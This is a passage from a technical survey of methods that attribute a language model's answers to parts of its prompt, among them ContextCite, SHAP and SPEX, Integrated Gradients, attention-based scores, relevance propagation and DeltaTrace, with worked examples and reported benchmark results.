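Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They judged each method by how far the answer's probability fell when the top-ranked sentences were removed, and by how well its scores predicted the effects of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. It also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with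 few runs. Its predictions were less accurate for single words than for sentences, possibly because words depend on each other more.

The clearest test of accuracy uses inputs where a planted instruction changed the model's answer, because the right source is known. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of cases in one set and 85% in another, each with about 20 cases.

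Repeated facts are harder to attribute than a planted instruction, which appears once and has a strong effect. Suppose five sentences state the same fact, and any one of them is enough to add 2 to the log-odds of the answer, with the others adding nothing more. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 0, and the Shapley value gives each 0.4. A formula like ContextCite's gives each about 0.125 even before the penalty, because a sentence makes a difference only when the other four are missing. Only one random version in 32 lacks all five, so we would expect 32 runs to show the effect just once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that repetition would cause problems and recommended holding out some random removals to test the fitted formula.

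Newer evaluations support their suspicion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had argued that when a model answers from memory, attribution would show this by pointing to no source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether attribution scores can separate claims that came from the input from claims that came from memory. It measures this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 runs reached 0.507 and leave-one-out reached 0.541. Across six models, leave-one-out ranged from 0.541 to 0.667, while removing the entire input did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. One explanation in the paper is that removing one passage has little effect when the model can produce the same claim from another passage or from memory. The ContextCite result is poor for a task the method should in principle handle, though it covers only one model and has a wide margin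 of error.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) finds that ContextCite's rankings of text blocks in long documents were only moderately stable when the number of runs rose from 64 to 128. It also examines a procedure that covers parts of a page to find the evidence behind an answer and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once on the page and 37% of those whose evidence had a copy. Tests that select their questions this way would contain too few of the cases where attribution is most likely to fail.

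### Starting with large pieces

Another way to save runs is to score paragraphs first, then score sentences or words only within the highest-scoring paragraphs. If a 20,000-token contract has 200 paragraphs of 100 tokens each, scoring the paragraphs and then every token in the top five takes about 700 runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) combines this hierarchical approach with using a smaller model in place of the one under study, and finds that smaller substitutes match the original model's scores less closely.

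A hierarchical search can miss redundant text. If two clauses of the contract give the same notice period, removing only one has almost no effect on the answer, and the search may discard both before it tests their individual words.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives a method for estimating leave-one-out effects and tests it on Llama-3.2-1B. The estimates are mathematically guaranteed to be accurate if the model has a property called stability. The method reduces computation but does not solve the problem of redundancy, since the true leave-one-out effect of a redundant sentence is zero.

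### Searching for a few strong interactions

Scores for single words can't show that "never" and "fails" work as a pair. A 1,000-word prompt has about 500,000 pairs of words, and far too many larger groups to check one by one. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. It chooses which words to remove using an error-correcting code, a technique engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. It then uses the pattern of changes in the output to identify the important combinations without checking each one.

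Kang and colleagues measured how well the resulting formula predicted the output when words were removed at random. On long inputs, it was up to 20% more faithful than single-word scores. They also tried it on a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, which GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which scores words separately, ranked the two occurrences of "trolley" as most responsible for the error. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. That is plausible, but the interaction shows only that the four words affected the answer jointly, not where the model learned the association.

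SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a prompt of 100 pieces. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when three words interact strongly as a group, pairs within the group usually do too. Their method removes random sets of words, then trains a series of small decision trees to predict the model's output from the words that remain. A tree can check for "never" and then for "fails", so it can learn the effect of the two together. The method then extracts the strongest interactions from the trees, and about 200 were enough in their tests. The resulting formula was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a LASSO formula with no interactions.

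Butler and colleagues also point out that SHAP scores did worse in this kind of test than predicting the average output every time. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees a particular division of the total but not good predictions for every subset.

The trees can miss an interaction when its words have no average effect individually or in smaller groups. For example, if either of two words alone reverses an answer but both together restore it, each word's average effect is zero, and a tree is unlikely to split on either one. The results are also harder to read than a list of word scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) makes the extraction step considerably faster and adds an optional correction for errors in the trees. It recommends the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 pieces or when many runs are available. A short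 conversation with a refinement prompt, split into phrases, would have fewer than 30 pieces.

### Large scores for words with little content

Shapley studies of prompts have repeatedly given high scores to words that carry little information. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) examined prompts about star ratings for 50 reviews and found that the last tokens had the highest scores. The researchers reasoned that these tokens help form a grammatical sentence, so they would support any rating. To correct for this, they subtracted the average scores for the other possible ratings.

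Grammar can't be the whole explanation, because Mohammadi found a similar pattern with a measure that already compares two answers. The current version of that study uses models from 2026 and scores each piece of the prompt by its effect on the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B". The flight question ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The final "B." influenced Muse Glimmer's answer more than any other piece, including every price and travel time. In the table, positive numbers favour flight A, the cheaper one.

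| Piece | Effect when it is the only piece present | Effect in the full question | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | +0.25 | +1.88 | +0.19 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.25 | +1.50 | −0.03 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | +0.06 | −2.31 | −0.37 |
| "or" (instruction) | −0.12 | −3.06 | −0.72 |
| "B." (instruction) | −4.94 | −2.00 | −1.30 |

Most of the Shapley values for prices and travel times are small because they average over prompts in which underscores replace many of the words. In such prompts, "$350" means little on its own, but "B." still pushes the model strongly towards that letter. In the full question, removing "2 hours" changed the answer more than removing "B." did, so the low scores don't show that the model ignored the flights. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models in the study chose it every time. However, the underscores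 don't fully explain the instruction's high scores, because removing "or" from the full question had a larger effect than removing any price or travel time.

A word can also score near zero because its effects cancel out. Adding "only" before "$200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then added "only" to 1,024 versions of the question with small changes in wording or layout. It raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The Shapley value of "only" was 0.03.

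A sentence can also have a large effect while getting little of the credit. Putting "You are a consumer." before the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562. The sentence received about 1% of the credit, while the share of the prices and travel times within the question rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. Much of the sentence's effect came from changing how the model responded to the other words.

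## Tracing influence through the network: gradients, relevance and attention

The methods in the last two sections change the prompt and measure what happens to the answer. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also follow the calculation backwards from the answer to each token. This usually takes only a few runs of the model, even for a long prompt. Dividing a result among the numbers that produced it is hard because a network multiplies and normalizes numbers as well as adding them, so each method needs a rule for doing it.

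### Embeddings and gradients

A language model first uses a table to replace each token with its embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. The rest of the run is arithmetic on those numbers. A gradient is a set of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope shows how fast the target's score would change if that number changed slightly. An ordinary run of the model is called a forward pass. A backward pass then works from the output back to the input and computes all the slopes at once.

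The simplest score of this kind, gradient times input, multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its slope and adds up the products. If the network were a plain weighted sum, the total would equal the effect of setting the embedding to zero.

Because a language model isn't a plain weighted sum, its gradient-times-input scores may not add up to the change in its output. Take the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 2), with zero as the reference for both inputs. The slope is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so gradient times input gives 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1 × 2 = 2 for x₂. The scores add up to 4, although f has only risen from 0 to 2. Leave-one-out also gives 2 and 2, because both inputs are needed, like the jointly necessary words in the previous section.

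Gradient times input can also miss an effect completely. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 2. At x = 3 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 2 to 0. Scores can similarly be near zero when a model is almost certain of its answer, because the log-probability can hardly rise any further.

In deep networks, gradients are also noisy and can differ a lot between nearly identical inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient times input ranked the tokens in LLaMA 2's prompts little better than random ordering.

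### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slopes along a straight line from the reference to the real input. The score for input $i$ is

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the real input, $x_0$ is the reference and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way between them. For a token, the score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding.

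In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 2). At a fraction α of the way, the point is (α, 2α) and the slopes are 2α for x₁ and α for x₂. Their averages along the line are 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each average by the distance its input moves gives scores of 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for x₂. The scores now add up to 2, the actual change in f, and they match the Shapley values for two jointly necessary words.

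This property, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the target's score on the real input minus its score on the reference. It holds exactly for the integral, but a computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. If the slopes are taken at the end of each step, a single step gives 2 and 2 again, the same as gradient times input. Four steps give 1.25 each, and 20 steps give 1.05 each.

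Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the path first raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raises x₂ from 0 to 2. f doesn't change during the first step, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 2. In the opposite order, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. Both paths satisfy completeness, and the straight line is a convention for treating the inputs evenly.

The straight line has another drawback for language models. The embedding table has one entry per token, and a point halfway between zero and the embedding of "sure" generally matches none of them. This point represents neither a weaker form of "sure" nor any other word, and the model never received it as input in training, but its slope still counts towards the average. Nguyen cites two variants of the method, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, which follow other paths and give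 different scores.

### Where completeness fails

Integrated Gradients also assumes that the output changes smoothly along the path. Many large models break this assumption because they are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A tiny change in the input can make the router pick a different expert, which makes the output jump.

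Gradients miss a sudden jump in the target's score. Suppose the score stays at 0 for the first half of the path, jumps to 2 when the router switches experts, and stays at 2 for the rest. The slope is zero wherever the program measures it, so the attribution scores add up to 0 instead of 2.

Nguyen tested this in 2026 on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, using 60 questions from a public dataset. The test measured the residual, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the real difference, as a percentage of that difference. When the router chose experts again at each step, the median residual did not fall steadily towards zero with more steps, as it should. It was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200.

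Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every step used the experts chosen for the real input. The median residual fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Freezing reduced the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. The same program was almost exact on a linear model, which makes a programming error unlikely. Choosing experts afresh at each step therefore caused most of the failure, though some residual remained without it.

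The drawback of freezing is that it changes the function under study. The reference input now passes through experts that the router might not have chosen for it, so the scores no longer add up to the difference between two ordinary runs of the model.

Despite the large residual, the scores were still useful for ranking tokens. For 91% of targets, removing tokens in the order of their scores lowered the target's score faster than removing them in a random order. The size of the residual was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. A residual is often acceptable for finding which tokens matter most, but not for reporting that a sentence contributed 40% of the effect.

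### Attention weights as evidence

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, move information between tokens through attention. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each position, called the query, the key and the value. At each position, the head compares the query with the keys of all the positions it can read. Softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the head uses these weights to average the values, which carry the information. Each layer has many heads.

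Attention weights are easy to extract, but they are an incomplete measure of a token's importance. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and the relevant numbers in their values are 0.1 and 5. The tokens then contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to the average, so the one with the smaller weight has the larger effect. The weights are also never negative, and they are the same whether the target is "Yes" or "No", so they don't show whether a token pushes the answer up or down. They also leave out the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network between the attention layers, where researchers have located much of a model's factual knowledge.

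Attention rollout, a method from 2020, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace attention back to the input. This accounts for the model having many layers but solves none of the other problems. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, its ranking of tokens was worse than a random one.

Researchers argued about whether attention explains predictions before transformers dominated the field. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out effects. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out effects was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. They also searched for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative review, the trained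 model put most weight on "waste", but moving the weight to "was" gave practically the same output. They concluded that a heatmap of attention weights shouldn't be presented as the reason for a prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand for each review, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They instead trained complete models to attend differently while making the same predictions. The resulting weights differed from the originals, but by less than Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones,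 so the original weights held information about which words mattered. On one medical dataset, though, the alternative weights worked just as well.

The dispute was mainly about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that attention could provide "an explanation; not the explanation". Both sides agreed that attention weights correlate weakly with the effect of removing words, which matters more for attribution scores than the dispute does.

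A further difficulty in transformers is the beginning-of-text token, a marker that many programs put before every prompt. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is useful to it, and many heads put the spare weight on this marker, which researchers call an attention sink. The marker also affects gradient methods. When Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to 120 questions, the chat's formatting tokens received 36% of the total absolute attribution, much of it on the beginning-of-text token, while the user's question received 25%.

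A high score for this marker may accurately reflect that the model would work badly without it, but the user learns nothing about the prompt from that score. The simplest fix is to keep the marker in the reference. Its embedding is then the same in the reference and the real input, so its Integrated Gradients score is exactly zero.

### Learning which attention to use

Attention weights are unreliable on average, but some heads may be informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) examined a model's answer about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head in layer 19 attended mainly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while others attended to apparently unrelated words.

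AT2 learns how much to rely on each attention head. It removes random parts of many training prompts, measures the change in the answer's probability, and fits one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts those changes. A token's score in a new prompt is the sum, over all heads, of each head's coefficient times the attention the token receives from that head.

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring an answer took less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 therefore uses less total compute than ContextCite, at 32 runs per answer, after about 2,000 answers. In tests on three models with at most eight billion parameters, AT2 did about as well as fitting a new formula to many removals for each answer, and it did better than averaged attention or gradients.

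AT2 can produce negative scores because its coefficients can be negative. But two tokens that receive the same attention from every head always get the same score, even if one supports the answer and the other opposes it.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the model's attention instead of reading it. They put three contradictory passwords into a long text and asked the model for the password. It answered with the first. When they added an increasing bias to the attention on the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer changed.

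Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), searches for the biases that make a given answer most likely. Each token $i$ has one bias $\alpha_i$, which the program adds before the softmax in every head and layer. The program then minimizes

$$-\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards biases that make the target more probable. The second makes extra attention costly, so that only tokens that help the target keep a high bias.

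To test the method, the team hid a sentence with a password in unrelated text and measured how much of the total score went to that sentence, the system prompt and the question. The table compares ABO with AT2, usually the best of the older methods in this test.

| Model and prompt length | Relevant tokens as a share of the prompt | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.5% | 21.2% | 41.8% |
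| LLaMA2-7B, 4,000 tokens | 1.9% | 6.6% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens | 0.7% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

ABO's share is two to three times as large, but most of the score still goes to irrelevant text because thousands of tiny scores add up. The ranking can be useful even when the relevant part's total is low. In the last row, a relevant token scores on average about 25 times as high as an irrelevant one with ABO, and about eight times as high with AT2. AT2's misplaced scores went especially to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

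The gains also appeared in a more practical test, in which Qwen3-14B answered questions about documents after the lowest-scoring tokens were deleted. With 95% of tokens deleted, it answered 51.2% of questions correctly using ABO's ranking and 36.2% using AT2's. With only 10% deleted, accuracy was almost equal for the two rankings.

In another experiment, increasing the attention on a misread word corrected 45 of 50 wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers chose those words by hand, so the result shows that attention can change an answer but not that ABO would have found the right words.

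ABO is slow because it has to repeat its search for every answer, and its results vary between runs. Its scores show where more attention would help the answer, whereas leave-one-out measures what happens when a token is removed. A low bias is also ambiguous, because a token can get one either by opposing the target or by being irrelevant, in which case the penalty pushes its bias down.

### Relevance propagation

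Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the method follows a conservation principle, which means that the contributions in every layer add up to the score being explained. If inputs of 3 and 1 are summed to give an output of 4, they get relevance of 3 and 1.

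AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, adds rules for the operations in a transformer that aren't sums. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance. In the example f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 2), the output is 2, so each input gets 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same split but needs a path to compute it. Operations with one input and one output pass on all the relevance, as do the layers that rescale numbers to a standard size.

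Softmax is harder to handle because it produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to this default behaviour rather than to any token, so the token scores may not add up exactly to the output. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also violate conservation, because they ignore the part of the network that encodes each token's position.

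The rules apply to individual operations, so the result can depend on how a programmer arranges the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with x₁ × x₂ × x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the program multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, x₃ gets 12 and the pair splits the other 12, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. In either order, leave-one-out gives each input 24 and Integrated Gradients gives each 8.

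A study by You and colleagues also measured how closely several methods agree with leave-one-out on BERT, an older model that classifies text. They included CP-LRP, a simpler form of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the values. The table lists their correlations for short film reviews beside the results of Achtibat and colleagues' removal test on LLaMA 2. That test measures how much faster the target's score falls when the program removes the highest-ranked tokens first than when it starts with the lowest-ranked.

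| Method | Removal test, LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia text | Correlation with leave-one-out, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | −0.05 |
| Attention rollout | −3.49 | 0.08 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 0.22 |

Relevance propagation does best in both columns, but a different version of it is better in each. The models also differ, so the results don't contradict each other. Both results are evidence against treating any of these scores as a low-compute estimate of leave-one-out effects. But leave-one-out gives redundant words a score of zero, so a method that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

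Relevance propagation also scores the parts inside the network, so it can locate individual neurons, which removing words from the prompt can't do. Achtibat and colleagues gave the model Phi-1.5 the text "The ice bear lives in the", which it continued with "Arctic", and traced the relevance to one neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strengthened another, found by tracing relevance for a sentence about sugar, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

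### DeltaTrace

AttnLRP divides up the output of a single run. It doesn't compare the prompt with a particular alternative, so its scores don't correspond to any measured change. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, divides up the change between two runs.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and compute the log-probability of the stored response.
2. Replace all the tokens under study with end-of-text markers at once, and compute the log-probability of the same response.
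3. Subtract the second log-probability from the first. This difference is the total to divide.
4. Go backwards through the network. At each operation, use the values from both runs to write the change in the output as a weighted sum of the changes in the inputs.
5. At the input, multiply the change in each token's embedding by the slopes that have reached it, and add up the products.

Step 4 replaces the tangent slopes of ordinary backpropagation, each taken at one point on a curve, with secant slopes, each taken between two points. Suppose an operation squares its input, and the input is 1 in the reference run and 3 in the original run. The output goes from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The tangent at 3 has a slope of 6, which predicts a change of 6 × 2 = 12. The secant has a slope of 8/2 = 4, which gives the exact change, 4 × 2 = 8.

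Products need another rule because both inputs can change at once. If $a$ and $b$ start at $a_0$ and $b_0$ and change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, their product changes by

$$\Delta(ab) = b_0\,\Delta a + a_0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The first term belongs to $a$ and the second to $b$. The last is an interaction, which exists only because both changed. DeltaTrace gives half of it to each input, so that

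$$\Delta(ab) = \bar{b}\,\Delta a + \bar{a}\,\Delta b$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages over the two runs.

In the example, x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 2. The average of x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets 1 × 1 = 1. The average of x₁ is 0.5, so x₂ gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. These values match Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP. The whole change of 2 comes from the interaction between the inputs, and each input gets half.

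With a different reference, DeltaTrace and AttnLRP give different scores. If the reference is (0.5, 1), f rises from 0.5 to 2, and DeltaTrace gives each input 0.75, for a total of 1.5. AttnLRP still gives each input 1, because its rule uses only the final values.

In an attention head, the weights and the values both change, so the program uses the average of each over the two runs. Softmax gets its own rule, because raising one weight lowers the others. If a weight changes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, its slope is the logarithmic mean

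$$\ell = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\log p_1 - \log p_0}.$$

The program subtracts a weighted average of the incoming slopes from each slope to account for competition between tokens, then multiplies the result by $\ell$. The same reasoning applies to the final softmax over the vocabulary.

Each rule reproduces the change in its operation exactly, so the backward pass preserves the total. The token scores, which can be positive or negative, therefore add up to the measured difference in nats. Users can add up the scores for a phrase or a passage without running the model again.

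As with Shapley values, such a sum is only a share of a joint effect. When an answer changes during a conversation, the meaning of the refinement prompt's total depends on which tokens the program replaces. If it replaces everything the user wrote, the total is the prompt's share of the effect of replacing all that text. If it replaces only the refinement prompt, the scores of the prompt's words add up to its leave-one-out effect.

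DeltaTrace uses only two actual inputs, so it avoids the points between embeddings that Integrated Gradients passes through. But a prompt full of end-of-text markers is also unusual input. Its equal split of interactions is also a convention, and the result depends on how the calculation is arranged, as with AttnLRP. With a zero reference, DeltaTrace divides x₁ × x₂ × x₃ at (2, 3, 4) as AttnLRP does, into 6, 6 and 12 if x₁ and x₂ are multiplied first, or 12, 6 and 6 if x₂ and x₃ are. Liang and colleagues list rules for ordinary attention, normalization and a type of recurrent memory, but not for a router's choice of experts.

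DeltaTrace takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, the typical times added up to 11.4 seconds, about 0.7 seconds each, and memory use peaked at 18.8 gigabytes, including the model. The program recomputes intermediate values one layer at a time and handles attention in small blocks, so the extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. DeltaTrace came first on most tasks in the comparison of seven methods described earlier.

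### Costs and requirements

| Method | Access needed | Passes per answer | Memory | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities | One forward per piece, plus one | As for an ordinary run | Yes |
| Shapley values, ContextCite | Log-probabilities | From 32 forward to many thousands | As for an ordinary run | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Weights | One forward, one backward | Also holds intermediate values | Yes, but noisy |
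| Integrated Gradients | Weights | One forward and one backward per step | As above, for each step | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Weights | One or two forward, one backward | As above, less with recomputation | Yes |
| Raw attention | Attention weights | One forward | Grows with the square of length if stored in full | No |
| AT2 | Weights | Less than one forward, after 64,000 for training | Can recompute attention as needed | Limited |
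| ABO | Weights, and control of attention | Many forward and backward | Also holds intermediate values | No clear sign |
| DeltaTrace | Weights | Two forward, one backward | Extra memory grows in proportion to length | Yes |

Leave-one-out is fast enough for a short conversation on a model that runs locally, and each of its scores is the effect of a change that someone could make to the prompt. Tracing saves far more time on the forty-page contract, where DeltaTrace takes three passes in total instead of one per token. A sensible combination is to trace the whole document first, then remove the few passages with the largest positive or negative scores, separately and together, to measure their effects directly.

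## Explaining one token, a whole answer or written reasoning

The same attribution method can give different scores for the same conversation, depending on whether the goal is, for example, to explain the next word or to find which part of the prompt led to the whole answer. These goals are nearly the same for a one-token answer such as "No", and Zhang and colleagues kept to such answers in their study of refinement prompts. They differ once the model writes a sentence or more, because each word then also depends on the words the model has already written.

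### Five choices behind a set of scores

Nguyen lists five choices that determine what a set of scores explains, and calls the set of choices an attribution contract. In Nguyen's example, a user asks a model to translate "The dog is black." into French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir." The table shows the choices for three questions about this translation.

| Choice | Which words helped to predict "noir"? | Which prompt words explain "noir"? | Which prompt words explain the translation? |
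|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Sum of the log-probabilities of all the words |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | The whole translation |
| Output explained | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Generation process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Can receive credit | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt only | Prompt only |

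Text held fixed stays in the model's input, but the method never replaces it with a reference or scores it.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to this example. When every earlier word could receive credit, most of it went to the generated prefix, "Le chien est". With the prefix held fixed, most of the credit went to "black". Both attributions are correct, because the French words make an adjective likely at that point and "black" determines which one. If the whole translation is the target, "dog" should also get a good share of the credit, because "chien" depends on it.

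All three columns involve the same left-to-right generation process, but diffusion language models don't generate text in that order. A common kind starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, so an explanation also has to specify the step. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) apply Integrated Gradients separately at each step and layer. This shows when a prompt word starts to support an answer and how strongly.

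### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on 120 factual questions, using Integrated Gradients and OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model from the previous section. The answers had at most 16 tokens. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the total absolute attribution was divided as follows.

| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens, which mark the turns of the conversation | 36% |
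| The model's own earlier output | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt, which contains standing instructions | 10% |

The model's own words therefore got slightly more credit than the question it was answering. Their share would probably be larger in a long answer, which has more earlier output to receive credit.

Nguyen then held the earlier output fixed and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. The rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and on average shared only 56% of their top five tokens. So excluding the earlier output also changes which prompt tokens look most important.

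For example, say the target's score is f = x₁ × x₂ + 1.5 × x₃, where x₁ and x₃ stand for prompt words and x₂ for a word the model has already written. The real input is (1, 2, 1) and the reference is zero for all three. Integrated Gradients splits the product equally, so x₁ and x₂ get 1 each and x₃ gets 1.5, which makes x₃ the most important prompt word. If x₂ is held at 2 throughout, x₁ no longer shares the product with x₂, so it gets the full 2 and overtakes x₃.

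### When the model's own words get the credit

Suppose a model summarises a company report and adds a founding date that isn't in the report. An attribution map for the date assigns most of the credit to the summary's preceding words and little to the report. Concluding from this that the report had nothing to do with the error would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

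The map shows only what helped the model predict the date at that point. If the preceding words were "The company was founded in", a date was almost certain to follow, so the high scores for those words are justified. But the model may have written them because of a passage in the report about the company's early years. The prompt can strongly influence an answer and still get a low score for one of the answer's later words.

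We can examine the report's part in the error by holding the summary so far fixed and scoring only the report's passages. This shows which passages made that particular date more likely once the model had begun the sentence. Nguyen points out in a footnote that these scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier output, not its full contribution. A passage that led the model to begin the sentence but had no further effect on the date would score near zero. To find it, we need either a longer target, such as the whole sentence, or a method that follows influence through the earlier words.

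### Logit, probability or log-probability

The score is also a choice, though less obviously so. In Nguyen's experiment, the logit, probability and log-probability of the same target token gave quite different rankings of the prompt tokens, even though the token with the highest logit for any given prompt also has the highest probability and log-probability.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
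|---|---|---|
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Probability and log-probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The probability of "No" depends on the logits of all the other tokens as well as its own. Suppose that "No" and "Yes" are the only possible answers, with logits of 2 and 1. Removing one word from the prompt lowers both logits by 2. That word has a score of 2 for the logit of "No" but 0 for its log-probability, because the difference between the two logits hasn't changed. Removing another word instead doesn't change the logit of "No" but raises that of "Yes" from 1 to 3. This second word has a score of 0 for the logit and 1 for the log-probability, so the two measures rank the words in opposite orders.

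Attributions of probability and log-probability also differ because the two measures give different weights to early and late changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. Suppose one word is responsible for the rise from 0.001 to 0.1 early on the path, and another for the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 later. The early word gets 4.6 nats and the late word 2.2 when log-probability is measured, but about 0.1 and 0.8 when probability is measured.

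Leave-one-out doesn't have this second problem when the target is a single token. It makes only one comparison per word, and the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on either scale. Nguyen's correlations also come from a model on which Integrated Gradients has large numerical errors, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Even so, explaining a logit is different from explaining a probability, and a map of scores is ambiguous unless its label specifies which one it explains.

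### Why "No" rather than "Yes"

Someone who asks why a model answered "No" usually wants to know why it didn't answer "Yes". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, built this comparison into the score. They call the alternative answer the foil, and subtract its scores from the target's, as in the earlier check for garbled prompts. With leave-one-out effects in log-probabilities, this gives

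$$\text{contrastive score} = \log\frac{p(\text{No} \mid \text{with})}{p(\text{No} \mid \text{without})} - \log\frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{with})}{p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{without})}$$

where "with" and "without" refer to the part of the prompt under examination.

The main example is the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary score usually gives the most credit to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit grammatically. Comparing "barking" with one of these alternatives, called the foil, largely cancels out the evidence that the two verbs share. When the foil is "crying", the explanation highlights "dog". When it is "walking", the explanation highlights "stop", presumably because people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

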